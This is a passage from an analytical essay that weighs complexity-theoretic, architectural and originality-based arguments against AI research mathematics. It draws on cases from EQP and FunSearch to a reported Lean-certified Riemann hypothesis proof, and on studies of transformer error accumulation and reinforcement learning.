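Premise 2 summarizes the theorems above. Premise 3 is also well supported, because a Turing machine can simulate any computer of current design without an enormous slowdown, including one built from the specialized chips that run neural networks. A computer that could keep adding processors without limit would be an exception, but there are physical reasons to think nobody can build one.

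Premise 1 is the controversial one. One objection is that mathematicians look for informal proofs, which are easier to find than formal ones. Dean and Naibo answer that finding the idea is usually much harder than formalizing it, so the measure is still informative. Another objection is that mathematicians want to know what is true, not just what follows from some axioms. Dean and Naibo reply that deciding truth is typically harder still, which would strengthen their conclusion.

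They are more concerned about a third objection, that Prov(Γ) contains infinitely many statements while mathematicians care about relatively few, and these might be easier than the rest. Successful automation would be evidence for this. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a guest post for the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, make four observations about the successes up to that point:

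- The questions that automated methods had settled were not ones that mathematicians would usually consider significant.
- This seemed to reflect in-principle limits on the methods and on the hardware.
- Most of the successes came from variants of brute force, which means generating candidates and testing each one.
- The statements were existential, so it was clear in advance that brute force could prove them if they were true.

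### Robbins algebras, Pythagorean triples and cap sets

The observations are based on three main cases. The first is about Boolean algebras, structures that obey the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". After a 1933 paper by Edward Huntington, Herbert Robbins proposed three short equations and asked whether every structure that satisfies them is a Boolean algebra. Neither he nor Huntington could answer it. Steve Winker later proved by hand that the answer would be yes if Robbins's equations implied that "x or y" equals x for some x and y.

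William McCune's program EQP found such a pair in 1996. It worked by combining equations into new ones and simplifying the results. Runs with other settings failed for several weeks before one succeeded, using eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. In that run, EQP tried to rewrite terms about 2.6 million times and generated 49,548 equations, but the derivation it found has 13 lines.

The second case is a problem for which Ronald Graham had offered $100. The problem is whether, for large enough n, every colouring of the numbers from 1 to n in red and blue must contain three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule and two colleagues showed in 2016 that it must, and that the smallest such n is 7,825. They used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. The solver found a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 with no such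 triple. To rule out every colouring up to 7,825, it had to show that no assignment satisfied a formula with 3,745 variables. The truth table for that formula would have 2^3745 rows, a number with 1,128 digits, but the solver could eliminate huge blocks of rows at once. It used more than four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores, and the proof took up more than 200 terabytes.

A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, with no three different strings whose digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. With four digits, this is the same as a group of cards in the game SET that contains no "set". In 2024 Google's system FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8, where the previous record was 496. There are more than 10^1975 collections of eight-digit strings, so FunSearch searched for programs that build large cap sets. A language model wrote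 short programs that ranked the strings, and a simple procedure added strings in that order, skipping any that would break the rule. Each program's score was the size of the resulting cap set. The system gave high-scoring programs back to the model as examples and repeated the process about 2.5 million times. A similar search raised the known lower bound on the size of the largest cap set for large n from about 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2194ⁿ.

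Dean and Naibo count all three as brute force because general-purpose settings, rather than facts about algebras, colourings or cap sets, controlled the order of the search. That description is reasonable for EQP but strained for FunSearch, which examined only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that nobody had properly explained why such a small search succeeded. A logician commenting on their post pointed out that people looking for an idea also do a type of brute force search. If every process of proposing and testing ideas counts as brute force, the term doesn't distinguish machines from mathematicians.

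The cases also show how a search for one object can prove a general statement. FunSearch's bound applies to cap sets for all large n, but an earlier construction by Yves Edel showed how to derive such a bound from a single finite object. Winker's lemma reduced a question about every Robbins algebra to a search for one pair. In both cases a person had proved the theorem that made the search sufficient. A search can therefore settle a statement that is not existential, as long as a person or program can supply such a theorem.

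### From hard in general to hard in particular

Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions and doesn't apply to a single conjecture. If one program always prints "provable" and another always prints "not provable", one of them is right about the Riemann hypothesis, and was right long before anyone had a proof. The difficulty was knowing which, and the undecidability theorems of 1936 don't measure that difficulty.

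The complexity bounds have the same gap. *Proving That Proving Is Hard* (2010), a post on a computational complexity blog, illustrates it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. In the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, a short formula can define the whole numbers up to an enormous limit. A short sentence can therefore express the claim that every whole number below that limit has twin primes above it. Fischer and Rabin proved that some true sentences of this theory have no proof shorter than 2^(cn), where n is the length of the sentence and c is a constant. They did not prove that the sentence about twin primes is one of them.

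Restricting a problem can make it much easier. Dean and Naibo give the example of Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2^m − 1 and a special, fast primality test. For arithmetic with only addition, Fürer (1982), in *The complexity of presburger arithmetic with bounded quantifier alternation depth*, found that the complexity falls by one exponential if we limit how often a sentence may switch between "for all" and "there is". Programmers have used restricted versions in practice. Reddy and Loveland, in *Presburger Arithmetic with Bounded Quantifier Alternation*, describe how decision procedures for addition help verify that programs are correct.

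A proof that is too long to write out in one system may be short in another. A reader commenting on *Proving That Proving Is Hard* gives an example heard from the mathematician Richard Borcherds, the self-referential sentence "I have no proof of fewer than 10^1000 symbols". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the system can prove it by checking all the shorter proofs, which takes an absurdly long time. Adding the axiom that the system is consistent shortens the proof to a few lines. So a lower bound on proof length applies to a particular system, and mathematicians who run into one can look for a better axiom.

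Showing that most cases are easy would do little to answer Rabin. Rybalov (2011), in *Generic complexity of first-order theories*, reviews problems that are hard or even undecidable in the worst case but feasible for almost all inputs. For example, *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that a fast algorithm gives the right answer for a share of all Turing machine programs that approaches 100 percent as the programs get larger. But the result is for machines whose tape has a left end, and nearly all random programs soon run off that end. Most programs that people would want to write are among the exceptions. Similarly, we would learn little about the conjectures mathematicians choose from a theorem that most statements are easy, or that most are hard.

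Mathematicians do not choose questions at random. They prefer ones that connect with existing theory and on which they can make some progress, which might make the chosen questions easier than average. They also keep returning to questions that nobody has been able to answer, which might make the selection harder. Dean and Naibo leave open whether the chosen questions are easier or harder than average, and suggest that work on automation could help to settle this.

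### Does it limit machines more than people?

None of these theorems gives people an advantage over machines. The bound on proof length applies to anyone who has to write the proof down. Undecidability rules out a machine that answers every question of a certain kind correctly, but nobody has shown that a person, or the whole profession, could answer them all either. Both people and machines can answer some of them. An argument in favour of people would also need the premise that human thought is not computable, which Lucas and Penrose tried and failed to establish.

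Dean and Naibo do not make that claim. They argue that the task is hard, and the logician who commented on their post accepted this but didn't see why it should stop AI from massively changing how proofs are found. Extra speed barely helps with the worst cases, as the figures for addition showed. But if the conjectures people care about are far from the worst case, a thousandfold increase in speed could make an enormous difference.

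### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about where a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Turing showed in 1939 that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers of the form "for every n there is an m", and Georg Kreisel later improved this to a universal statement, which has the simpler form "for every n".

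Jeffrey Lagarias gave a version in 2002 that is easy to state. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every positive whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ).

Here exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so σ(12) = 28. H₁₂ is about 3.103, which makes the right-hand side about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds.

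A computer can repeat this calculation for many numbers. A single failure would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, but because the statement covers infinitely many numbers, no amount of checking could prove it. Some patterns in number theory fail only at very large numbers. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails when the limit is 906,150,257.

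Dean and Naibo gave this as a reason to expect that many open questions would remain beyond automated methods. Most well-known conjectures about numbers are universal or more complicated, so brute force could not prove them directly. But they also noted that "The Riemann hypothesis has a proof" is an existential statement, even though the hypothesis itself is universal. A machine can therefore get around the obstacle by searching through possible proofs instead of values of n, since one correct proof covers every n.

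They raised a further problem with using logical form to measure difficulty. Once we have proved a statement, our axioms also prove that it is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, which has the simplest form. How complicated a statement looks therefore depends partly on what mathematicians have discovered about it.

The four observations gave reason not to expect a proof like the one Alpöge produced with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. The proof refutes the first observation as a description of what AI can do, since Dean and Naibo's best-known examples of significant questions were the Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. It also refutes the suggestion that automated successes would be limited to existential statements.

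The proof is hard to describe as brute force. According to Torres, Quanta's report describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Dean and Naibo had said that people usually settle old problems by importing methods from other subjects or developing new theory, and had contrasted this with how machines worked. Calling the discovery a search through possible proofs would not distinguish it from any mathematician's work. The observation about in-principle limits was partly an inference from the weak record, so it now needs independent support, such as theorems about what particular kinds of neural network can compute.

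The basic argument concluded that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without finding a proof, and one of them found it within months with an AI system. The system therefore seems to have reduced the difficulty substantially. A defender could reply that an expert guided the work, but that matters for the claim that AI can do mathematics without people, which is a different claim.

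Premises 2 and 3 of the basic argument are unaffected. Provability has been known to be undecidable since 1936, and no computer will decide every case. But the complexity of Prov(Γ) does not accurately measure how hard it is to settle the questions mathematicians ask, so that part of premise 1 fails. A useful measure would have to apply to individual problems, as Timothy Gowers's informal measure does. He considers how much help an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that there will always be statements that neither people nor machines can settle.

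Dean and Naibo had allowed for this outcome, writing in their summary that "nothing in principle rules out" a newspaper report the next day that an automated system had settled a Millennium-style question. They also said that enough successes could make the basic argument look obsolete. They were wrong to think that such a result was probably a long way off, and none of the theorems they cited supported that estimate.

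### Is learning from data intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use complexity theory to make a related argument, that building human-like AI by learning from data is infeasible in practice, even with ideal data. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of human behaviour in different situations and must use them to find a program, within some size limit, whose behaviour in new situations is human-like at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

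Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that learning is hard if the examples can come from an arbitrary distribution, but human behaviour has a particular structure, and the proof doesn't show that data with this structure is hard to learn from. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that such behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to favour some patterns over others, since a bias that suits the data can make learning feasible.

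The objection is correct. As in the basic argument, the difficulty of a family of problems doesn't establish the difficulty of the particular one someone wants to solve. Even a repaired theorem would need a further premise to show a limit on AI mathematics, because a program doesn't have to behave like a person to find a proof that Lean accepts. EQP was not human-like, and it settled a question that Robbins and Huntington could not.

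## Arguments from how language models compute

The undecidability and complexity theorems apply to every computer, but some critics make narrower claims about language models only. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, does a limited amount of computing for each, and has to build on what it has already written. These critics infer that errors must accumulate over a long proof, or that some problems need more computing than the model can do. Between 2023 and 2025, experiments in which models failed at long multiplications and puzzles seemed to support both inferences.

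### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, gives the best-known version of the argument about errors. He supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun, then at Meta, concluded that such models are "doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem without a major redesign. He listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they are not good for. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the verdict in September 2025.

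The formula can also be applied to the steps of a proof. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, it gets 1,000 steps right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument depends on three assumptions: the chance of an error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

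Now suppose a reliable check follows each step and the model has up to three tries at each step. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999. The retries add little computation, because the model needs only about 1,010 tries in total.

This figure also depends on assumptions. The check must accept every correct step and reject every wrong one, and the three tries must fail independently. Each step must be possible to judge separately, and the correct steps must add up to a proof. For formal proofs, Lean comes very close to meeting the first condition. It does not guarantee that the steps add up to a proof, because it will accept a valid lemma that does not help prove the theorem, so a system also needs a way to abandon unpromising routes.

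A model can also recover without an external check. Its chain of thought may contain a mistake and then a correction, and the final proof can still be right. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, derived a bound that allows for this. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step when everything so far is right, and let c be the chance of getting back to the right result after an error. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

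sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

and in the long run sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the model ends up right about 1 percent of the time. With c = 0.5, it ends up right 98 percent of the time, however long the task. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because they counted only recoveries by luck, where a wrong input happens to give the right output. That is reasonable for a calculation that nobody looks back over, but not for a writer who rereads.

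LeCun's formula is not specific to machines. A mathematician who got 99 percent of steps right and never reread anything would finish a 1,000-step proof correctly about once in 23,000 attempts.

### A fixed number of layers

LeCun also objected in his lecture that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, using information from earlier positions. A longer input requires more computation in each layer but does not add layers. If a problem requires a long series of steps, each depending on the last, the network may run out of layers before it finishes.

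*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves a formal version of this. If a transformer answers immediately and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates for "and", "or", "not" and "most of these inputs are true". The limit comes from the same parallel design that makes it practical to train transformers on an enormous scale.

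Tracking the order of five cups while someone keeps swapping them is probably outside TC⁰. A machine with 120 states, one for each possible order, could do it by updating its state after each swap. But a transformer that must name the final order immediately has only its fixed stack of layers, however many swaps there are. The task is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹, which complexity theorists generally expect but nobody has proved.

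A chain of thought lets the model write down the order after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for different numbers of tokens written before the answer.

| Tokens of working for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with a very small memory, of size about log n |
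| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved along its tape. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then finds the most recent token that records a write at that position, which shows what is on the tape there. So t tokens are enough to simulate t steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in its survey of such results that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the chain.

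The constructions use slightly idealized transformers, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many steps may be impractical. So the theorem doesn't show that a particular model can do a particular task. But the claim that transformers have a ceiling "in principle" requires that no transformer could do the task, and the theorem refutes that for every problem an ordinary computer can solve.

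### "Hallucination Stations"

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in four steps that some tasks are beyond the ability of any language model and any agent built on one.

1. Given a prompt of N tokens, a model performs about N²d operations, where d is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The total does not depend on what the prompt asks.
2. Some problems need more operations than that. This follows from the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time.
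3. No computation can reliably give the right answer in fewer steps than the problem needs.
4. So if a prompt of length N contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

Steps 2 and 3 are correct, but step 1 counts only the operations needed to process the prompt and produce the first token. Sikka and Sikka found that a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, which is the number a model of its size needs for one pass over the prompt. Each token the model then generates requires more operations, so the total grows with the length of the answer.

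In one of their own examples, a model is asked to list every string of length k made from two tokens. There are 2ᵏ such strings, or 1,024 for k = 10. A model that writes out the list does new computation for each token, so the computation available grows with the computation required.

Step 4 would not follow even for a single pass. Another of their examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ operations by the usual method. The matrices have 2n² entries, so the length N of a prompt that contains them is at least 2n² tokens. The model then performs N²d operations, which is at least 4n⁴d and therefore more than n³.

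Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each basic operation is as limited as before, but Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that many limited operations can add up to any computation in P. Their other reason, that the token budget is far too small for many tasks, is correct in practice. Checking by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and no model or person will write all of them down. However, a model with access to a programming language can write a short program that uses a more efficient method than brute force.

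They also argue that agents cannot reliably check each other's work, because checking is often harder than the task itself. This may be true when the task is to find the shortest route, but a formal proof is far easier to check than to find.

The remaining claim is that some problems have cases that a model cannot solve when it works alone with a fixed limit on its output. Sikka and Sikka say that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. So their theorem gives no reason to expect a limit on the systems that mathematicians now use.

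### Multiplication by GPT-4

Theorems about what a transformer could compute do not show what trained models do. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested trained models on three tasks that could be made harder by increasing their size: multiplication, logic puzzles about which attributes belong to which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

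They then trained the older model GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. Training it for much longer, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, did not help.

Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models were matching patterns rather than following a method. The parts of a calculation had appeared more often in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82.3 percent of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

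This was good evidence about the models of 2023, but it did not establish a limit on transformers. Dziri and colleagues noted that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. They suggested combining models with planning modules and methods for refining a first answer, and developers have since done something similar.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025 developers were training models to write a long chain of thought before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested several of these models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, getting pairs of people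 across a river, and rearranging blocks.

The main experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without the long chain of thought. Each model had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model failed completely on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

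Two further findings seemed to point to a more serious problem than careless mistakes. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt also hardly helped, even though they then only had to carry it out.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, made three objections. Writing out a solution takes about ten tokens per move, so solutions for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models also stopped early on purpose, with a note that the pattern continued and that the full answer would be very long. Finally, the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving an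 impossible puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticized the researchers for including unsolvable puzzles.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He said he had run too few trials for a firm statistical result.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the collapse came at much smaller sizes. The solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first wrong move around the 40th of 255. Most models failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed the models to write programs because they wanted to test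 reasoning rather than the ability to get the right answer with tools.

They reply convincingly that output limits and impossible puzzles do not explain a wrong move after 40 correct ones. But Lawsen's test suggests that the models had a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and failed when carrying it out step by step.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of why accuracy collapses so suddenly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up as the model attends to many similar tokens, and that it makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly how many kinds of wrong token compete with the right one. For q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length L is

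1 − exp(−1/(rL²)).

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. If the chance of an error were the same at every step, as in LeCun's formula, a model that scored 63 percent at length 100 would score 80 percent at length 50 and 40 percent at length 200. Accumulating noise therefore produces something like a collapse in accuracy without any sudden failure of reasoning.

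Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, including a Tower of Hanoi task in which the prompt supplied the method, while the constant-error formula did not fit. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced the model to use a particular method. Some of the noise was also avoidable. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt when it was told to treat numbers as polynomials, so that each digit carried a label for its place.

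### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a 20-disk version of the puzzle that the reasoning models had failed to solve with eight disks. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, and gave it no tools.

1. A program asks the model for one move only. The prompt contains the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
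2. The program throws away any answer that is too long or badly formatted, since these are signs that the model is confused.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It uses the winning move and the resulting position to write the next prompt.

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, k the lead required, and s the number of steps. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance of completing the whole task is

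[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this chance is about 0.999 for the 20-disk puzzle. Without voting, it would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. At the same error rate, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger.

Voting works without an outside judge, but only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and mistakes do not recur at the same step. Meyerson and colleagues checked for recurring mistakes by running the model twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

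Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that these conditions fail in the checkers puzzle from the Apple study. Most moves are easy, but on a few the model gives a wrong answer more than half the time, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With one move per prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini could not get past the version with 11 checkers on each side, which takes 143 moves, even though the same approach had completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

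Asking the model to predict eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed extended the range to 13 checkers on each side, or 195 moves. The difficult moves also varied from model to model, which suggests that they reflect the tendencies of particular models and that combining several models could help.

An exact check is much more powerful than a vote here. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A vote among its answers will usually choose the wrong one. But if a program can recognize a right answer, it has a 99.4 percent chance of finding one among ten independent tries.

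The million-step result refutes the claim that errors must ruin any long piece of work by a language model. It doesn't show that a model can find a long proof, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. In research, choosing the steps is usually harder than carrying them out.

### From a bare network to a system with a proof checker

The theorems in this debate will remain true even if models improve. A transformer with limited precision that answers immediately cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. If each of a process's n steps has an independent probability e of error, and errors cannot be corrected, the process succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If a model can write only a fixed number of tokens, some problems will need more computation than it can do.

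These theorems describe a network that writes one answer and stops. A research system can save a lemma to a file and use it weeks later, so the length of one answer doesn't limit how many steps it can work through. It can pursue several approaches and drop those that fail. It can also use Lean to check whether a formal proof is wrong, and often to find the faulty line, before building on it.

The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, shows how much checking matters. Lean accepted all 17 million lines. A system that wrote that many lines without checking, and made a mistake in only one line per million, would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of getting them all right.

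LeCun could reply that adding memory, search and a proof checker is the major redesign he said was necessary. His claim would then be consistent with the results of 2026, but it would no longer imply a limit on AI mathematics. The language model in such a system still writes one token after another, and the additions are ordinary software.

A proof checker can only test what the model produces. If a proof depends on an idea that the model has no chance of producing, neither more attempts nor a perfect checker will help.

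## Arguments that machines cannot be original

The question of whether a machine can have a new idea is much older than language models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later critics took this as a limit on all computers.

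Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think a machine could be original, but didn't show that no machine could be. He added that machines often surprised him, because people do not see all the consequences of their own instructions. This second reply is weak, since a pocket calculator can surprise its user without being original. His better reply was that people could build a machine that learns, and that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

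Language models are machines of this kind. Developers know how to order a model to train on text, but they don't know how to order it to prove an open conjecture, because nobody knows the steps of a proof. Anyone who wants to apply Lovelace's remark to language models therefore needs a premise about what a machine can get from learning.

### The imitation argument

The usual premise is that a language model only imitates. The argument then runs as follows.

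1. A language model learns to reproduce the patterns in text that people wrote.
2. A system that learns in this way can only repeat or rearrange what its sources contain.
3. Rearranging existing ideas never produces an original one.
4. So a language model cannot go beyond its sources.

Premise 1 describes pre-training but leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for being correct rather than familiar. Premise 2 may be true, but it rules out very little, because every formal proof is a rearrangement of axioms and known rules. If premise 3 were also true, hardly any human proof would be original either.

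The conclusion is also ambiguous. Going beyond the sources could mean doing a task better than any of the people who supplied the examples, settling a question that none of them could settle, or inventing a concept that none of them had. A machine might do one of these without the others.

### Playing better chess than the teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a transformer on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly beginner level. The model learned only to predict the next move, yet it played at a rating of about 1,500.

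Their explanation is that different players make different mistakes. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position, and 10 percent choose each of six worse moves. A model that copied players at random would find the best move 40 percent of the time, while one that always picked the most common move would find it every time. Developers can make a model do the latter by lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less likely continuations.

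This works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60 percent of them fall for the same trap, so will the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,500, it did not outperform those players, and they suggested that its training data was not diverse enough. The experiment still shows that an imitator can outplay everyone it imitates by filtering out their errors, without having to find a move that no player would have considered.

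### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became far stronger than any person. So a machine can discover good strategies that nobody taught it, at least within the fixed rules of a game. Language models are harder to judge because their reinforcement learning starts from a network that has already learned from human text. The training might teach the network new ways of reasoning, or it might only make the network use good reasoning it was already capable of more often.

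Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared base models, which had only been pre-trained, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested models of several sizes from the Qwen and Llama families on six sets of problems.

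The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model was nearly 30 percent ahead of its base model with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

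Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 90 percent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has about a 99 percent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

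A base model might also reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school-level problems, the base model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly at least once, and for 24 of these at least one answer had sound reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made models more efficient without giving them new reasoning patterns. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

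Researchers at NVIDIA disputed this the following month in *ProRL* (2025). They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its success rate on single attempts rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. It also learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. On several mathematics benchmarks, though, the gain disappeared or reversed when the models were allowed many attempts at each problem (high k), as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also been distilled from a stronger one, so it was not an ordinary base model.

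*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from three families. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The results support the view that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but some of the new reasoning may have come from the teacher.

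Even if Yue and colleagues are right about ordinary reinforcement learning, their result does not establish the imitation argument, because they compared trained models with base models, not with the mathematical literature. A base model can have a small chance of writing a mathematical argument that no person has written, and training can raise that chance enough for the argument to appear.

This can determine whether a model ever finds a long proof. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right with probability 0.5. Its chance of writing the whole proof is less than one in 10³⁰, so in practice it never will. If training raises the probability to 0.97 per step, the chance of a complete proof is about 5 percent, and 15 attempts will probably be enough. Each step was already within the base model's range, but only the trained model can find the proof in practice. Yue and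 colleagues acknowledge that high values of k are a problem because even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

### Erdős's unit distance problem

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal language models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing problems. None of the model's sources had disproved the conjecture, which concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

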